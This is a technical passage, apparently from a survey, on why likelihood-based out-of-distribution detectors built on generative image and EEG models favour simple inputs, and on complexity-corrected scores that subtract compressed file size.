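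| Images scored | Glow trained on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (held out) | Clothing | 2.958 |
| Digits | Clothing | 1.833 |
| Digits | Digits | 1.262 |
| CIFAR-10 (held out) | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 2.389 |
| House numbers | House numbers | 2.057 |

Both foreign sets required over one bit per dimension less than the images the model was made for. The CIFAR-10 model used about 3,300 fewer bits for a house number than for a held-out CIFAR-10 photograph. Histograms showed the whole group of foreign scores shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images could not have caused the difference.

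These figures also allow a rough split of code length into entropy and divergence. The entropy of the house-number images is at most their mean code length under any model, and a Glow trained on them averaged 2.057 bits per dimension. So at least 0.332 of their 2.389 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model is divergence, or about 1,020 bits per image. For digits under the clothing model, the divergence is at least 0.571 bits per dimension. Divergence therefore added many bits to the foreign images' code lengths, but their entropy was low enough that the totals were still below those of the models' own data.

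The same reasoning fits what Nalisnick and colleagues found when they trained Glow on house numbers and tested it on CIFAR-10. The model gave the CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than the house numbers, as a detector requires. The CIFAR-10 images are more complex, so entropy and divergence both raise their expected code length. A likelihood detector tested on a single pair of datasets can therefore look either excellent or useless, depending on which dataset it was trained on.

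The effect appeared in other pairs of datasets. A model trained on celebrity faces gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. A model trained on ImageNet photographs gave house numbers a higher likelihood than ImageNet photographs, and did the same by a much smaller margin for CIFAR-10 and the related set CIFAR-100. The effect also appeared in RealNVP (another flow), PixelCNN (an autoregressive model) and a VAE.

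Nalisnick and colleagues then checked whether the problem was specific to flows by examining the two terms of the change-of-variables formula separately. The bell-curve term was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs, as it should be, but the stretching term (the Jacobian determinant) was higher for them by a much larger amount. That term alone can't explain the problem, because house numbers still came out as more likely after the team rebuilt Glow to stretch every input equally. Stopping training early would not have helped either, since the problem was present throughout training.

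### Likelihood compared with file size

Two or three datasets are too few to show whether complexity is the common factor. Serrà and colleagues compared twelve, including two they made themselves: images of a single random colour and images of random noise. The table gives results for PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, trained on CIFAR-10. The last column shows a method that uses no trained model and treats images with large PNG files as foreign.

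| Images scored | Mean cost in bits per dimension | AUROC of the model's code length | AUROC of PNG size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 0.43 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.55 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.83 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.19 | 0.083 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.27 | 0.526 | 0.483 |
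| CelebA (faces) | 2.42 | 0.624 | 0.414 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2.43 | 0.643 | 0.452 |
| TinyImageNet | 2.51 | 0.642 | 0.548 |
| Road signs | 2.51 | 0.599 | 0.357 |
| Random noise | 8.22 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Held-out CIFAR-10 images have an average code length of 2.21. The five datasets with much shorter code lengths contain visibly simpler images, and the detector almost always scores these as less shifted than the held-out CIFAR-10 images. Apart from noise, no dataset other than CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 0.65.

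For two of the sets, the entropy is known from how Serrà and colleagues generated the images. A noise image consists of independent random values with 256 levels each, so its entropy is 8 bits per dimension. A single-colour image takes 24 bits to describe, 8 for each colour channel, which is 0.008 bits per dimension. Subtracting these entropies from the mean code lengths leaves a divergence from the model of about 0.22 for noise and 0.24 for single colours. Although the divergences are almost equal, the mean code length for noise is 33 times that for single colours, and entropy accounts for almost all of the difference. As a result, the detector catches all of the noise images and almost none of the single-colour ones.

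They measured the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size across all the images together, using two models (Glow and PixelCNN++), two training sets and three lossless compressors (PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF). The correlation was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for those trained on FashionMNIST. The choice of compressor made little difference. A correlation of −0.96 means that a linear fit to PNG size accounts for about 92% of the variance in log-likelihood.

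These correlations pool all the datasets, including noise and single colours, which lie at the two extremes of complexity and push the correlations up. They don't measure how closely the score follows complexity among the ordinary inputs of a single deployment. The trained model also contributes something beyond PNG size. It does no better than PNG size for house numbers, but it raises the AUROC from 0.357 to 0.599 for road signs and from 0.414 to 0.624 for the faces in CelebA. Serrà and colleagues used the relation between score and complexity to build a corrected score, which subtracts the compressed size from the model's code length.

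Datasets differ in many ways besides complexity, so Serrà and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took the noise images, replaced each block of 2 by 2 pixels with its average colour, and scored the result with models trained on CIFAR-10. They repeated this with blocks 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, the last of which makes the whole image one colour. The likelihood rose at every step, so simpler images scored as more normal even though their content was no closer to the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

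Averaging random values over larger blocks also pulls them towards mid-grey, so the later images in this experiment have less contrast as well as less detail. The original values have a standard deviation of about 74 grey levels, while the averages of 32-by-32 blocks have a standard deviation of only about 2.3. Lower contrast and less detail both reduce the entropy, so the experiment supports the general claim but doesn't show how much of the effect comes from contrast.

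### Adding noise to the foreign images

If foreign images escape detection because their entropy is low, raising their entropy should make them detectable. Kim and Yoon (2026) tested this in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, using Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on celebrity faces. They added Gaussian noise to the house-number images only and increased its standard deviation σ from 0.001 to 0.02. With the weakest noise, the detector failed as usual. Above a σ of about 0.01, the AUROC was close to 1.

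Their analysis gives a lower limit on the entropy of the noisy images. Let h be the original entropy in bits per dimension, and measure σ in the same units as the pixel values. The new entropy is then at least

½ log2(2^(2h) + 2πeσ²)

For example, suppose out-of-distribution images have an entropy of 2 bits per dimension, a little less than Glow needed for house numbers. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 grey levels, too faint for most people to notice, raises the entropy to at least 3.47 bits. Even before the divergence is added, that is as much as Glow needed for CIFAR-10 photographs in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment. If the pixel values in Kim and Yoon's experiment run from 0 to 1, this noise has a σ of 0.01, about the level at which they saw the detector start to work.

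The noise also makes the house numbers more foreign, because clean photographs do not contain this kind of grain. The experiment therefore changes both the divergence and the entropy, but the formula for the lower limit omits the divergence. Kim and Yoon rule out another explanation, that any loss of recognisable content makes an image look foreign. They cite earlier work in which reducing foreign images to a constant colour, which removes all content, made the reversal worse.

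Kim and Yoon's detector adds noise to every input, because an operator cannot add it only to foreign inputs without already knowing which ones are foreign. It adds more noise to inputs that look less like a stored collection of normal images. Kim and Yoon also tested a version that gives the flow only the noise, without the image, and it performed about as well as the full method across ten pairs of datasets. The input's resemblance to the stored images still sets the strength of the noise, so this version does use information about the input, but the flow's likelihood only measures how strong the noise is.

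### Rectified flows and brain recordings

The same pattern appears in rectified flow, a newer and more capable type of model than those in the 2018 and 2019 experiments. Rectified flow is related to diffusion and learns to turn noise into images along nearly straight paths. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use it. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) trained a rectified flow model on half of CIFAR-10's training images and computed likelihoods for held-out images by following the path back to noise. The images with the highest likelihood were plain and compress well, while those with the lowest were highly detailed. They show this with example images and do not report a correlation for the likelihood.

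They do report a correlation with compressed size for another score, which they developed to detect whether an image was in the training set. It measures the distance between an image and the average of the network's predictions from noisy versions of that image. On held-out images, the correlation was 0.83 for CIFAR-10, 0.88 for house numbers and 0.78 for TinyImageNet. The score is a reconstruction error, not a code length, but the correlations are still informative because each was computed within a single dataset, without noise or blank images to inflate it.

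Images are not the only data affected. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained a closely related model on hospital recordings from a collection of more than 2,300 people, cut into two-second segments with 19 channels. They then altered test recordings in ways that imitate real technical errors, each at three strengths, and measured how well the likelihood separated altered segments from unaltered ones. The numbers are AUROCs:

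| Alteration | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate too high (125, 150 or 200 Hz instead of 100) | 0.369 | 0.275 | 0.143 |
| Fast activity filtered out (above 45, 30 or 15 Hz) | 0.461 | 0.246 | 0.016 |
| Slow activity filtered out (below 2, 4 or 8 Hz) | 0.475 | 0.445 | 0.367 |
| Channels in the wrong order (10%, 50% or all of them) | 0.607 | 0.793 | 0.823 |

At a sampling rate of 200 Hz, one second of brain activity fills a window meant for two, so the curves look smoother. Filtering out fast activity also smooths them. In both cases, the detector gets worse as the error gets larger, because a smoother recording takes fewer bits to encode. Missing these errors can be harmful, as the accuracy of a classifier that labels EEGs as normal or abnormal fell almost to chance on the 200 Hz recordings. More training data made the likelihood detector worse at catching the sampling-rate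 error. On a second hospital's recordings, the AUROC for the strongest smoothing filter was even lower, at 0.007.

The channel test is useful because it leaves complexity almost unchanged. Reordering the channels does not alter any of the curves and adds at most the information about which order was chosen, which for 19 channels is 57 bits in a segment of 3,800 values. Practically all of the change in the mean score must therefore come from the divergence, and the detector works in this test. It also did well, with AUROCs between 0.927 and 0.950, when Bomatter and Gouk measured the voltages against a different reference electrode or combination of electrodes. The likelihood evidently responds to how unfamiliar an input is, and a monitor can detect this response unless a large drop in entropy hides it.

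### False alarms on complex normal inputs

The reversed rankings above are all misses, in which foreign inputs take too few bits to encode. A complexity alarm is the opposite error, a false alarm on a normal input that takes too many. The formula predicts both errors, but there is far less experimental evidence on false alarms, mainly because the usual benchmarks compare one dataset with another and do not record which normal inputs exceed the threshold.

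The comparisons between datasets provide only weak evidence. Serrà and colleagues point out that CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet share some classes of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10, so part of their content is familiar. Both take more bits to encode than CIFAR-10 on average. But the published scores combine the shared classes with the others, so unfamiliar content may explain the difference.

Bomatter and Gouk provide more direct evidence by examining which unaltered test segments got the most extreme likelihoods. Completely flat segments got the highest, and segments with high-amplitude artefacts (disturbances that do not come from the brain, such as those caused by movement) got the lowest. An alarm for low likelihood would therefore flag the artefacts first, although they come from the same collection of recordings as the training data. Amplitude matters as well as shape, because doubling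 the size of every fluctuation adds one bit per value to the entropy. Similarly, in the rectified-flow result, the detailed CIFAR-10 photographs with the lowest likelihoods were ordinary held-out images.

Both findings rest on examples from the two ends of the scale. Neither study sets a threshold on the likelihood and counts how many of the normal inputs above it are complex. It is debatable whether an alarm about an EEG artefact counts as a false alarm, since a clinician may well want to know that a segment is unusable.

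Studies of "simplicity bias" concern which features a classifier relies on, not how many bits an image takes, so they do not fill this gap. Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, use the term for the tendency of classifiers to rely on features that are easy to learn. In their example, an image shows a dog and a shark together in the ocean. The classifier relies on the dog, a class it has learned, and does not account for the implausible scene.

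To test this directly, an operator could sort held-out normal inputs by PNG size, set a score threshold that flags 5% of them overall, and count the flagged share in each size group. Suppose, for illustration, that the score and PNG size both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.8 among normal inputs, a value assumed here rather than measured for any likelihood. The false-positive rate would then be about 35% among the busiest tenth of inputs, those with the largest PNGs, and less than 2% among the rest. The busiest tenth would cause about 70% of all false alarms. On a mixed stream, the overall rate would still be the expected 5%, so the operator might not notice the imbalance. If the weather then made every picture as busy as that top tenth, the monitor would flag about one picture in three, even if none contained an unfamiliar animal.

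## Why generative models favour simple inputs

Likelihood correlates closely with input complexity, but complexity may not be the reason that likelihood detectors fail. Images of house numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, but a model trained on those photographs could have given house numbers so little probability that their simplicity made no difference. Researchers have proposed five explanations for why this doesn't happen. Some concern what a density measures, even in a perfect model, and others concern what neural networks learn from images.

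### The most probable image is not a typical one

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), a follow-up to their original experiments, Nalisnick and colleagues trace the failure to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero with one coordinate, most samples lie near the peak. With 3,072 independent coordinates, as many as there are values in a CIFAR-10 image, the density is still highest where every coordinate is zero, but a sample lands near that point only if all 3,072 coordinates happen to be small at once.

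If each coordinate has a variance of 1, the squared distance from the peak averages 3,072, so nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about 55 units from the peak, called the typical set. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, prove a bound which implies that fewer than one sample in ten billion has a squared distance that differs from 3,072 by more than 25%. Yet the density at the peak is e^1536 times the density in the shell, which makes the code length at the peak about 2,216 bits shorter. Images of house numbers may similarly lie in a region where the density is high but from which the model never draws samples.

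Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, give a reason to doubt that high dimension alone causes the reversal. They ran images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and fitted flows to the 1,792 features it computes for each image. Flows fitted to the features of faces or of house numbers had AUROCs close to 1 against the other datasets, and a flow fitted to CIFAR-10 features reached 0.73 against house numbers. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the images, so the reversal should have persisted if high dimension were its only cause. The typicality paper itself reports that detection results for the same pair of datasets vary drastically between types of generative model, although all of them model the same number of dimensions.

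### High density with almost no probability

Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region with a tiny volume can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability. Kamkari and colleagues argue that simple images lie in such regions because they have a low local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways an input can vary and still be the same kind of input. For example, a sheet of paper in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 2 and fills almost none of the room's volume.

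Suppose a model spreads nearly all its probability evenly over a region with width 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions. It puts the remaining probability, 2^−1000, in a second region that has width 1/4 in 2,000 of the dimensions and width 1 in the others. The second region's volume is 2^−4000, so its density is 2^3000 times that of the first. Encoding a point there takes 3,000 fewer bits than encoding one in the first region, but the model generates such a point only once in 2^1000 samples.

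The Glow results fit this pattern. The Glow model trained on house numbers needed about 6,319 bits per image, so there are at most roughly 2^6319 typical house-number images. The model trained on CIFAR-10 needed about 7,339 bits for each of these images, a probability of 2^−7339. It therefore gives all the house numbers together a probability of at most about 2^−1020, which is why it never generates one. Each CIFAR-10 photograph is less probable under this model, at 10,641 bits, but there are vastly more such photographs.

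In this form, the explanation is close to the entropy identity, since images that can vary in fewer ways have lower entropy. Published estimates of intrinsic dimension that Kim and colleagues cite support this explanation. Depending on the method, they are 26 or 11 for CIFAR-10 and 19 or 7 for house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues also improved detection by checking intrinsic dimension together with likelihood. Their account doesn't explain why a model that wasn't trained on house numbers should have a dense region around them.

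### The same data in different coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection, which is that a density depends on the coordinates in which somebody records the data. Suppose normal inputs consist of one brightness value x between 0 and 1, with density 2x, so that dim inputs are rare. Somebody could record x² or x⁴ instead and lose nothing, because both conversions are reversible. The density in the new coordinate is the old density divided by the slope of the conversion:

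| Recorded value | Density for a dim input (x = 0.1) | Density for a bright input (x = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

A detector that flags low densities would flag the dim input in the first case, fail to distinguish the two inputs in the second, and flag the bright input in the third. Yet all three densities are exactly correct, and dim inputs are equally rare in each case. A change of coordinates can reshape a density in even more ways when there are many dimensions, so even a perfect density does not guarantee correct detection unless there is a reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

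Glow is a flow, which means it is a reversible change of coordinates. Nalisnick and colleagues found that house numbers ranked below CIFAR-10 photographs in Glow's output coordinates but above them in pixel coordinates. Pixel coordinates are not the whole explanation, because house numbers still ranked higher in a version of Glow that stretches every input equally, where the change of coordinates cannot affect the ranking.

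The argument is also weaker for code lengths of stored files, because an 8-bit image has a probability, not just a density, and converting the file to another lossless format does not change that probability. Coordinates still matter before the image is stored, because a camera's brightness curve determines which differences in light remain after rounding. For densities, changing the coordinates changes the entropies in the entropy identity but not the divergences, so only the complexity part of the score depends on how someone chose to record the data.

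### Errors in the fitted model

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the failures to the fitted models rather than to likelihood itself. It argues that house numbers score well because the model misestimates the distribution of normal images. It also proves that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which foreign distributions matter. Intuitively, for any detector, there are possible foreign inputs in the region it treats as most normal. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) had similarly argued that people who distrust a classifier's outputs on foreign inputs should also distrust a generative model's likelihoods there, since both come from the same kind of network.

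The misestimation can be extremely small. If the true probability of a house number among CIFAR-10 images is zero, a model that moves only 2^−1020 of its probability to house numbers is still almost perfect on normal images, and training barely penalises the error. Kirichenko and colleagues prove more generally that, for any bounded model density, finite training set and finite list of foreign images, there is another density that matches the model on every training image and is arbitrarily high on the foreign ones. Both densities fit the training data equally well, so the network's architecture and training procedure must determine which one is learned.

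Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to raise the likelihood of one dataset while lowering that of another. The flows learned to give the first dataset higher likelihoods, including when it was CIFAR-10 photographs and the second was simpler images of house numbers. Simplicity alone therefore doesn't force a model to rank the house numbers as normal.

In a synthetic experiment, Kim and colleagues removed differences in complexity by drawing normal and foreign inputs from two Gaussians with equal entropy but different means. They then fitted flows to 10,000 normal samples. A perfect model would give the normal inputs the higher average likelihood. The fitted flows separated the two groups well in low dimensions, but in most settings the AUROC fell towards 0.5 as the number of dimensions grew into the thousands. When the researchers swapped the two distributions, the AUROC was 1 in most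 cases. The decline also disappeared when they replaced the network's ReLU-like activation function with a hyperbolic tangent. So details of the network can make a likelihood detector fail even when the inputs do not differ in complexity. However, the flows here stopped separating the groups rather than assigning higher likelihoods to the foreign inputs, and Kim and colleagues have not observed this effect in real data.

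A correct ranking does not prove that a model's estimates are accurate, either. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) discusses energy-based models, in which a network assigns each input an unnormalised score that determines its relative probability. Some of these models give the usual foreign images lower likelihoods than normal ones, but the paper's experiments indicate that their densities at foreign inputs can be inaccurate too.

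### What networks learn about neighbouring pixels

Estimation error is too broad an explanation to predict which foreign images will get high likelihoods. Kirichenko and colleagues found a mechanism that does by examining the layers of a flow. Each layer uses the half of the values it leaves unchanged to shift and rescale the other half. If a layer can predict the changing values accurately, subtracting the prediction leaves small remainders, which it can then magnify. This magnification increases the stretching term and therefore the likelihood.

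In one common flow design, the fixed and changing pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so every changing pixel has fixed neighbours. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours whatever the picture shows, so a small flow trained on clothing could predict the pixels of handwritten digits as easily as those of clothes. Magnification was largest in plain backgrounds and large patches of one colour, which are common in simple images.

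Besides predicting pixels from their neighbours, a flow can pass information about the image from one layer to the next. Kirichenko and colleagues built a flow whose layers alternately change the bottom half of the image based on the top and the top half based on the bottom. The first layer predicted its half poorly, but the next two reconstructed theirs almost perfectly, even for digits, which the flow had never seen. The top of a digit cannot be inferred that accurately from its bottom, but the second layer could reconstruct it because the first had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half.

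They then tried to block both shortcuts. In one version, information had to pass through three layers before it could help predict the part of the image it came from. In another, a narrow bottleneck limited how much information the prediction network could pass on. For flows trained on clothing, both changes gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits. For flows trained on faces, they improved the ranking, but house numbers still scored slightly higher than faces.

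*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions and Features* (Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues, 2020) measured how much of the likelihood comes from such local patterns. It compared separate Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and a very large collection of small web images. For every pair of models, the rank correlation between their likelihoods exceeded 0.96. A model trained on house numbers thus ranks images in almost the same order as one trained on animals and vehicles. This is a problem for a monitor, whose score should depend on which data its developers called normal.

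A crude local measure ranks images in close to the same order as the likelihood from a full Glow model. Schirrmeister and colleagues took each pixel's difference from the average of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, looked up how common that difference was, and added up the log-probabilities over the image. These sums had a rank correlation of more than 0.83 with the full model's likelihoods. For Glow models limited to patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the correlation was more than 0.95.

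A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In their most direct test of whether likelihood depends on texture or content, Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. To a human viewer, each mixture resembles the image that supplied the phases. But the likelihoods of the mixtures had a correlation of more than 0.8 with those of images that shared their amplitudes, and less than 0.05 with those of images that shared their phases. The amplitudes determine how smooth or busy an image is, so the likelihood depended on roughly what a compressor measures and hardly on the objects in the image.

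They also replaced the convolutional parts of Glow, which process small neighbourhoods, with fully connected ones, which have no built-in preference for nearby pixels. After training on images of clothing, the new model was much worse at predicting such images, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9. But its AUROC for distinguishing digits from clothing was 0.81, compared with 0.15 for the convolutional version. A better average fit to normal data evidently does not guarantee better detection. The comparison used only one pair of simple greyscale datasets, so it isn't clear that the change would help on photographs.

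The ordinary convolutional Glow encodes information about objects, but this information contributes little to the total log-likelihood. The network produces its output in three stages, and swapping the last-stage values between two images also swapped the objects they showed. When Schirrmeister and colleagues used only the last stage's contribution to the log-likelihood as the score, the AUROC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 rose from 0.088 to 0.929. For CIFAR-100, whose images are more similar to CIFAR-10's, it rose only from 0.517 to 0.600.

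### Why tables of data rarely show the effect

Tabular data, such as medical measurements or payment records, offer a way to test these explanations, because they usually have fewer dimensions than images and no neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues fitted a simple flow to each of the 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection benchmarks, and scored inputs by likelihood alone. The flow's average AUROC was 0.858, higher than that of any of the 13 other detectors they tried. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 only on the yeast dataset, where it was 0.465 and eight of the other detectors also scored below 0.5.

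Kim and colleagues don't count yeast as a case of the image problem. Their definition requires that most rival detectors beat the likelihood, and that each of those does so by more than a set margin. This test is lenient towards the flow, since a dataset doesn't count if even one rival beats the likelihood only slightly. But the largest margin by which any rival won on any dataset was only 0.166, so a stricter test would probably have changed little.

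One of their explanations is dimension. Differences in entropy add up over dimensions faster than random variation does. Suppose foreign inputs cost 0.1 bits less than normal ones in each dimension, and the difference varies by 1 bit (one standard deviation) independently in each. The AUROC is then about 0.38 with 10 dimensions, 0.16 with 100 and practically zero with 3,072. To test this on images, Kim and colleagues converted them into lists of roughly independent components and kept either many or few of these:

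| Normal images | Foreign images | AUROC with 1,024 components | AUROC with 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.084 | 0.349 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.852 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.998 | 0.948 |

Using fewer dimensions moved every result towards 0.5, but did not move any of the reversed results past it. High dimension therefore seems to amplify an existing ranking, whether right or wrong. The result on InternetAds, the tabular dataset with the most features (1,555), is consistent with this, since the likelihood still reached an AUROC of 0.875.

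Their other explanation is that the columns of a table are less strongly related than the pixels of an image. They measure this by dividing the intrinsic dimension of a dataset by its number of features. The ratio is at most 0.02 for four standard image datasets but, for example, 0.42 for a table of satellite measurements and 0.81 for one of waveforms. The flow failed to rank among the top two detectors on 28 of the tabular datasets, and 82% of those had a ratio below 0.5. This doesn't show that a low ratio goes with poor detection, because we would also need the percentage for the other 19 datasets.

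On images, the likelihood ranking reverses when the foreign inputs have lower entropy than the normal ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which group has the higher entropy in real tables. If anomalies in these benchmarks tend to be more scattered than normal records, likelihood would detect them for the same reason that a model trained on house numbers detects CIFAR-10 photographs. A monitor for tabular data could still miss a failure that makes records simpler, such as a sensor that keeps sending the same value.

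### Better-fitting diffusion models

If the problem is estimation error, more accurate models might rank foreign images correctly. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) provides some evidence, using models that treat coarse structure and fine detail separately. In one version, a wavelet transform splits each CIFAR-10 image into a coarse image of 16 by 16 pixels and the remaining detail. One diffusion model learns the coarse images, and another learns the detail given the coarse image. The wavelet transform preserves volume in the space of images, so the log-likelihood of the whole image is the sum of the two models' log-likelihoods. A second version separates coarse structure from detail with a Laplacian pyramid instead.

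The table shows results for models trained on CIFAR-10. The first column of numbers is the average code length of normal test images, and the other two are AUROCs:

| Model | Bits per dimension | House numbers | Images of one constant colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 3.35 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| PixelCNN++ | 2.92 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Diffusion model with a single scale | 2.49 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Cascaded model, Laplacian pyramid | 2.36 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
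| Cascaded model, wavelets | 2.35 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The models that fit better also detect better here, but the AUROCs are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues scored their own models by how far an image's code length lies from the model's average, in either direction. Images that take far fewer bits than average therefore count as foreign. This scoring alone could turn the 0.00 for constant images into 1.00. The figures for the older models come from other publications, and Glow's figure varies a lot between publications. It is 0.24 here and 0.088 in Schirrmeister and colleagues' experiments.

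A fairer comparison is with an earlier two-sided typicality test that Li and colleagues also list, which had an AUROC of 0.46 on house numbers. An AUROC of 0.74 is a real improvement on that, but we can't tell from it whether house numbers now take more bits than CIFAR-10 photographs or still take fewer. It is also unclear what caused the improvement. The cascaded models fit normal images better, which should help if the problem is estimation error, but they also model coarse structure separately, which should help if the problem is local patterns.

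### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Most of these explanations are compatible. The accounts based on typical sets and on intrinsic dimension both describe how a model can assign high density to an image in a region it almost never samples. The research on neighbouring pixels explains how training produces such regions around images the model has never seen, and so specifies the kind of estimation error that Zhang and colleagues have in mind. Complexity is therefore one cause of the failure, but only in combination with the model's own properties. A simple image gets a short code only if the model relies on regularities that the image shares with the training data, and changing the model can correct the ranking of the same images.

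The three explanations imply different remedies. If dimension were the main cause, reducing it should remove the reversal, but reducing it to 30 components did not. If poor fit in general were the cause, every reduction in bits per dimension should improve detection. If local patterns are the cause, a model that improves its fit by predicting neighbouring pixels better should be no better at detection. The fully connected Glow supports this last explanation, since it has a worse fit but a better AUROC. A controlled test would compare cascaded and single-scale models with equal code lengths on normal images, using raw likelihood as the score.

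Researchers disagree about what a perfect model would do, and the answer depends on the foreign inputs. If they never occur among normal data, a perfect model gives them zero probability in any coordinates, and Zhang and colleagues are right that a model can miss them only through estimation error. Photographs of house numbers are probably close to this case. But a shifted stream can also consist of inputs that are individually normal. If a camera trap suddenly produces only empty pictures, a perfect model still gives each picture a high probability, because empty pictures were always common. Improving the model therefore won't make their code lengths rise.

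## Subtracting complexity from the score

Changing the reference model is one way to stop simple foreign inputs from looking normal. A cheaper way is to keep the model, estimate how complex each input is, and subtract that estimate from the score. Serrà and colleagues do this with a generic compressor such as PNG. If L(x) is the compressor's code length for an input x and p is the reference model, their score is

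S(x) = −log2 p(x) − L(x)

Both terms are in bits per dimension, and a higher S means a more foreign input. To compute S, a program runs the reference model on the input, compresses the same input losslessly, and divides the compressed size (without the file header) by the number of values in the input. The method needs no second model and has no parameters to tune.

### What the subtraction cancels

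For inputs from a distribution Q, the mean code length under the reference model is H(Q) + KL(Q‖p). A lossless compressor can't beat the entropy on average either, so its mean code length is H(Q) plus some waste W(Q), the extra bits it uses compared with an ideal code for Q. The entropy cancels in the subtraction:

mean S = KL(Q‖p) − W(Q)

If the compressor wastes the same number of bits on every kind of input, the corrected score ranks streams by their divergence from the model alone. Suppose the operator of the forest camera has a compressor that wastes 0.8 bits per dimension on everything. The three streams from the earlier example then get these scores, in bits per dimension:

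| Stream | Code length under the model | Code length under the compressor | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures | 3.3 | 3.8 | −0.5 |
| Simple and foreign (boats) | 2.5 | 2.3 | +0.2 |
| Busy but familiar (deer behind leaves) | 4.15 | 4.6 | −0.45 |

An alarm that goes off above −0.2 now catches the boats and ignores the deer behind leaves. The uncorrected code length got both wrong.

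Now suppose the compressor encodes calm water poorly and wastes 1.8 bits per dimension on the boats. Their score falls to 1.0 − 1.8 = −0.8, below that of normal pictures, and the monitor misses them again. Alarms caused by complexity can also return. If the compressor encodes leaves well and wastes only 0.3 bits per dimension on the busy pictures, they score +0.05 and set off the alarm.

The correction therefore depends on the compressor wasting a similar number of bits on different kinds of input. The boats' divergence is 0.7 bits per dimension higher than that of normal pictures, so the ranking reverses if the compressor wastes over 0.7 bits per dimension more on boats than on normal pictures. An operator can't rule this out in advance, because it depends on foreign inputs that nobody has seen yet.

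### The score as a likelihood ratio

Let p0 be the compressor's implied model, which gives x the probability 2^−L(x). Measured in bits for the whole input, the corrected score is

S(x) = log2 [p0(x) / p(x)]

Serrà and colleagues read this as a comparison between two explanations of x, one that it came from the reference model and the other that it came from p0, which covers images of any kind. By Bayes' rule, if the two explanations are equally probable beforehand, S is the logarithm of the odds in favour of p0 given x. A boat picture at +0.2 bits per dimension has a total score of about 614 bits, so the odds are 2^614 to 1. If we assumed beforehand that normal pictures were a million times more common, the total would fall by only 20 bits. These odds are less conclusive than they sound, because they compare only two explanations and both may be poor.

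This reading suggests zero as the alarm threshold, since a positive score means that the compressor predicts the input better than the model does. But this threshold is sensitive to inefficiency in the compressor. If the compressor wasted 1.1 bits per dimension on every input, the boats would score −0.1 and fall below the threshold, even though they would still rank well above normal pictures at −0.8. Serrà and colleagues list other options, such as inspecting only the highest-scoring inputs, taking a quantile of the scores of normal data, or tuning the threshold on known foreign data. They tested none of these thresholds and reported only AUROC, which measures how well the score ranks inputs but not how many false alarms a threshold would cause.

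### Results across datasets, models and compressors

The next table shows AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10, first with the plain code length and then with each of three lossless compressors. FLIF is the newest of the three and usually makes the smallest files.

| Foreign images | No correction | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |
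| Faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| Faces (FaceScrub) | 0.646 | 0.750 | 0.797 | 0.859 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |
| Road signs | 0.609 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.931 |

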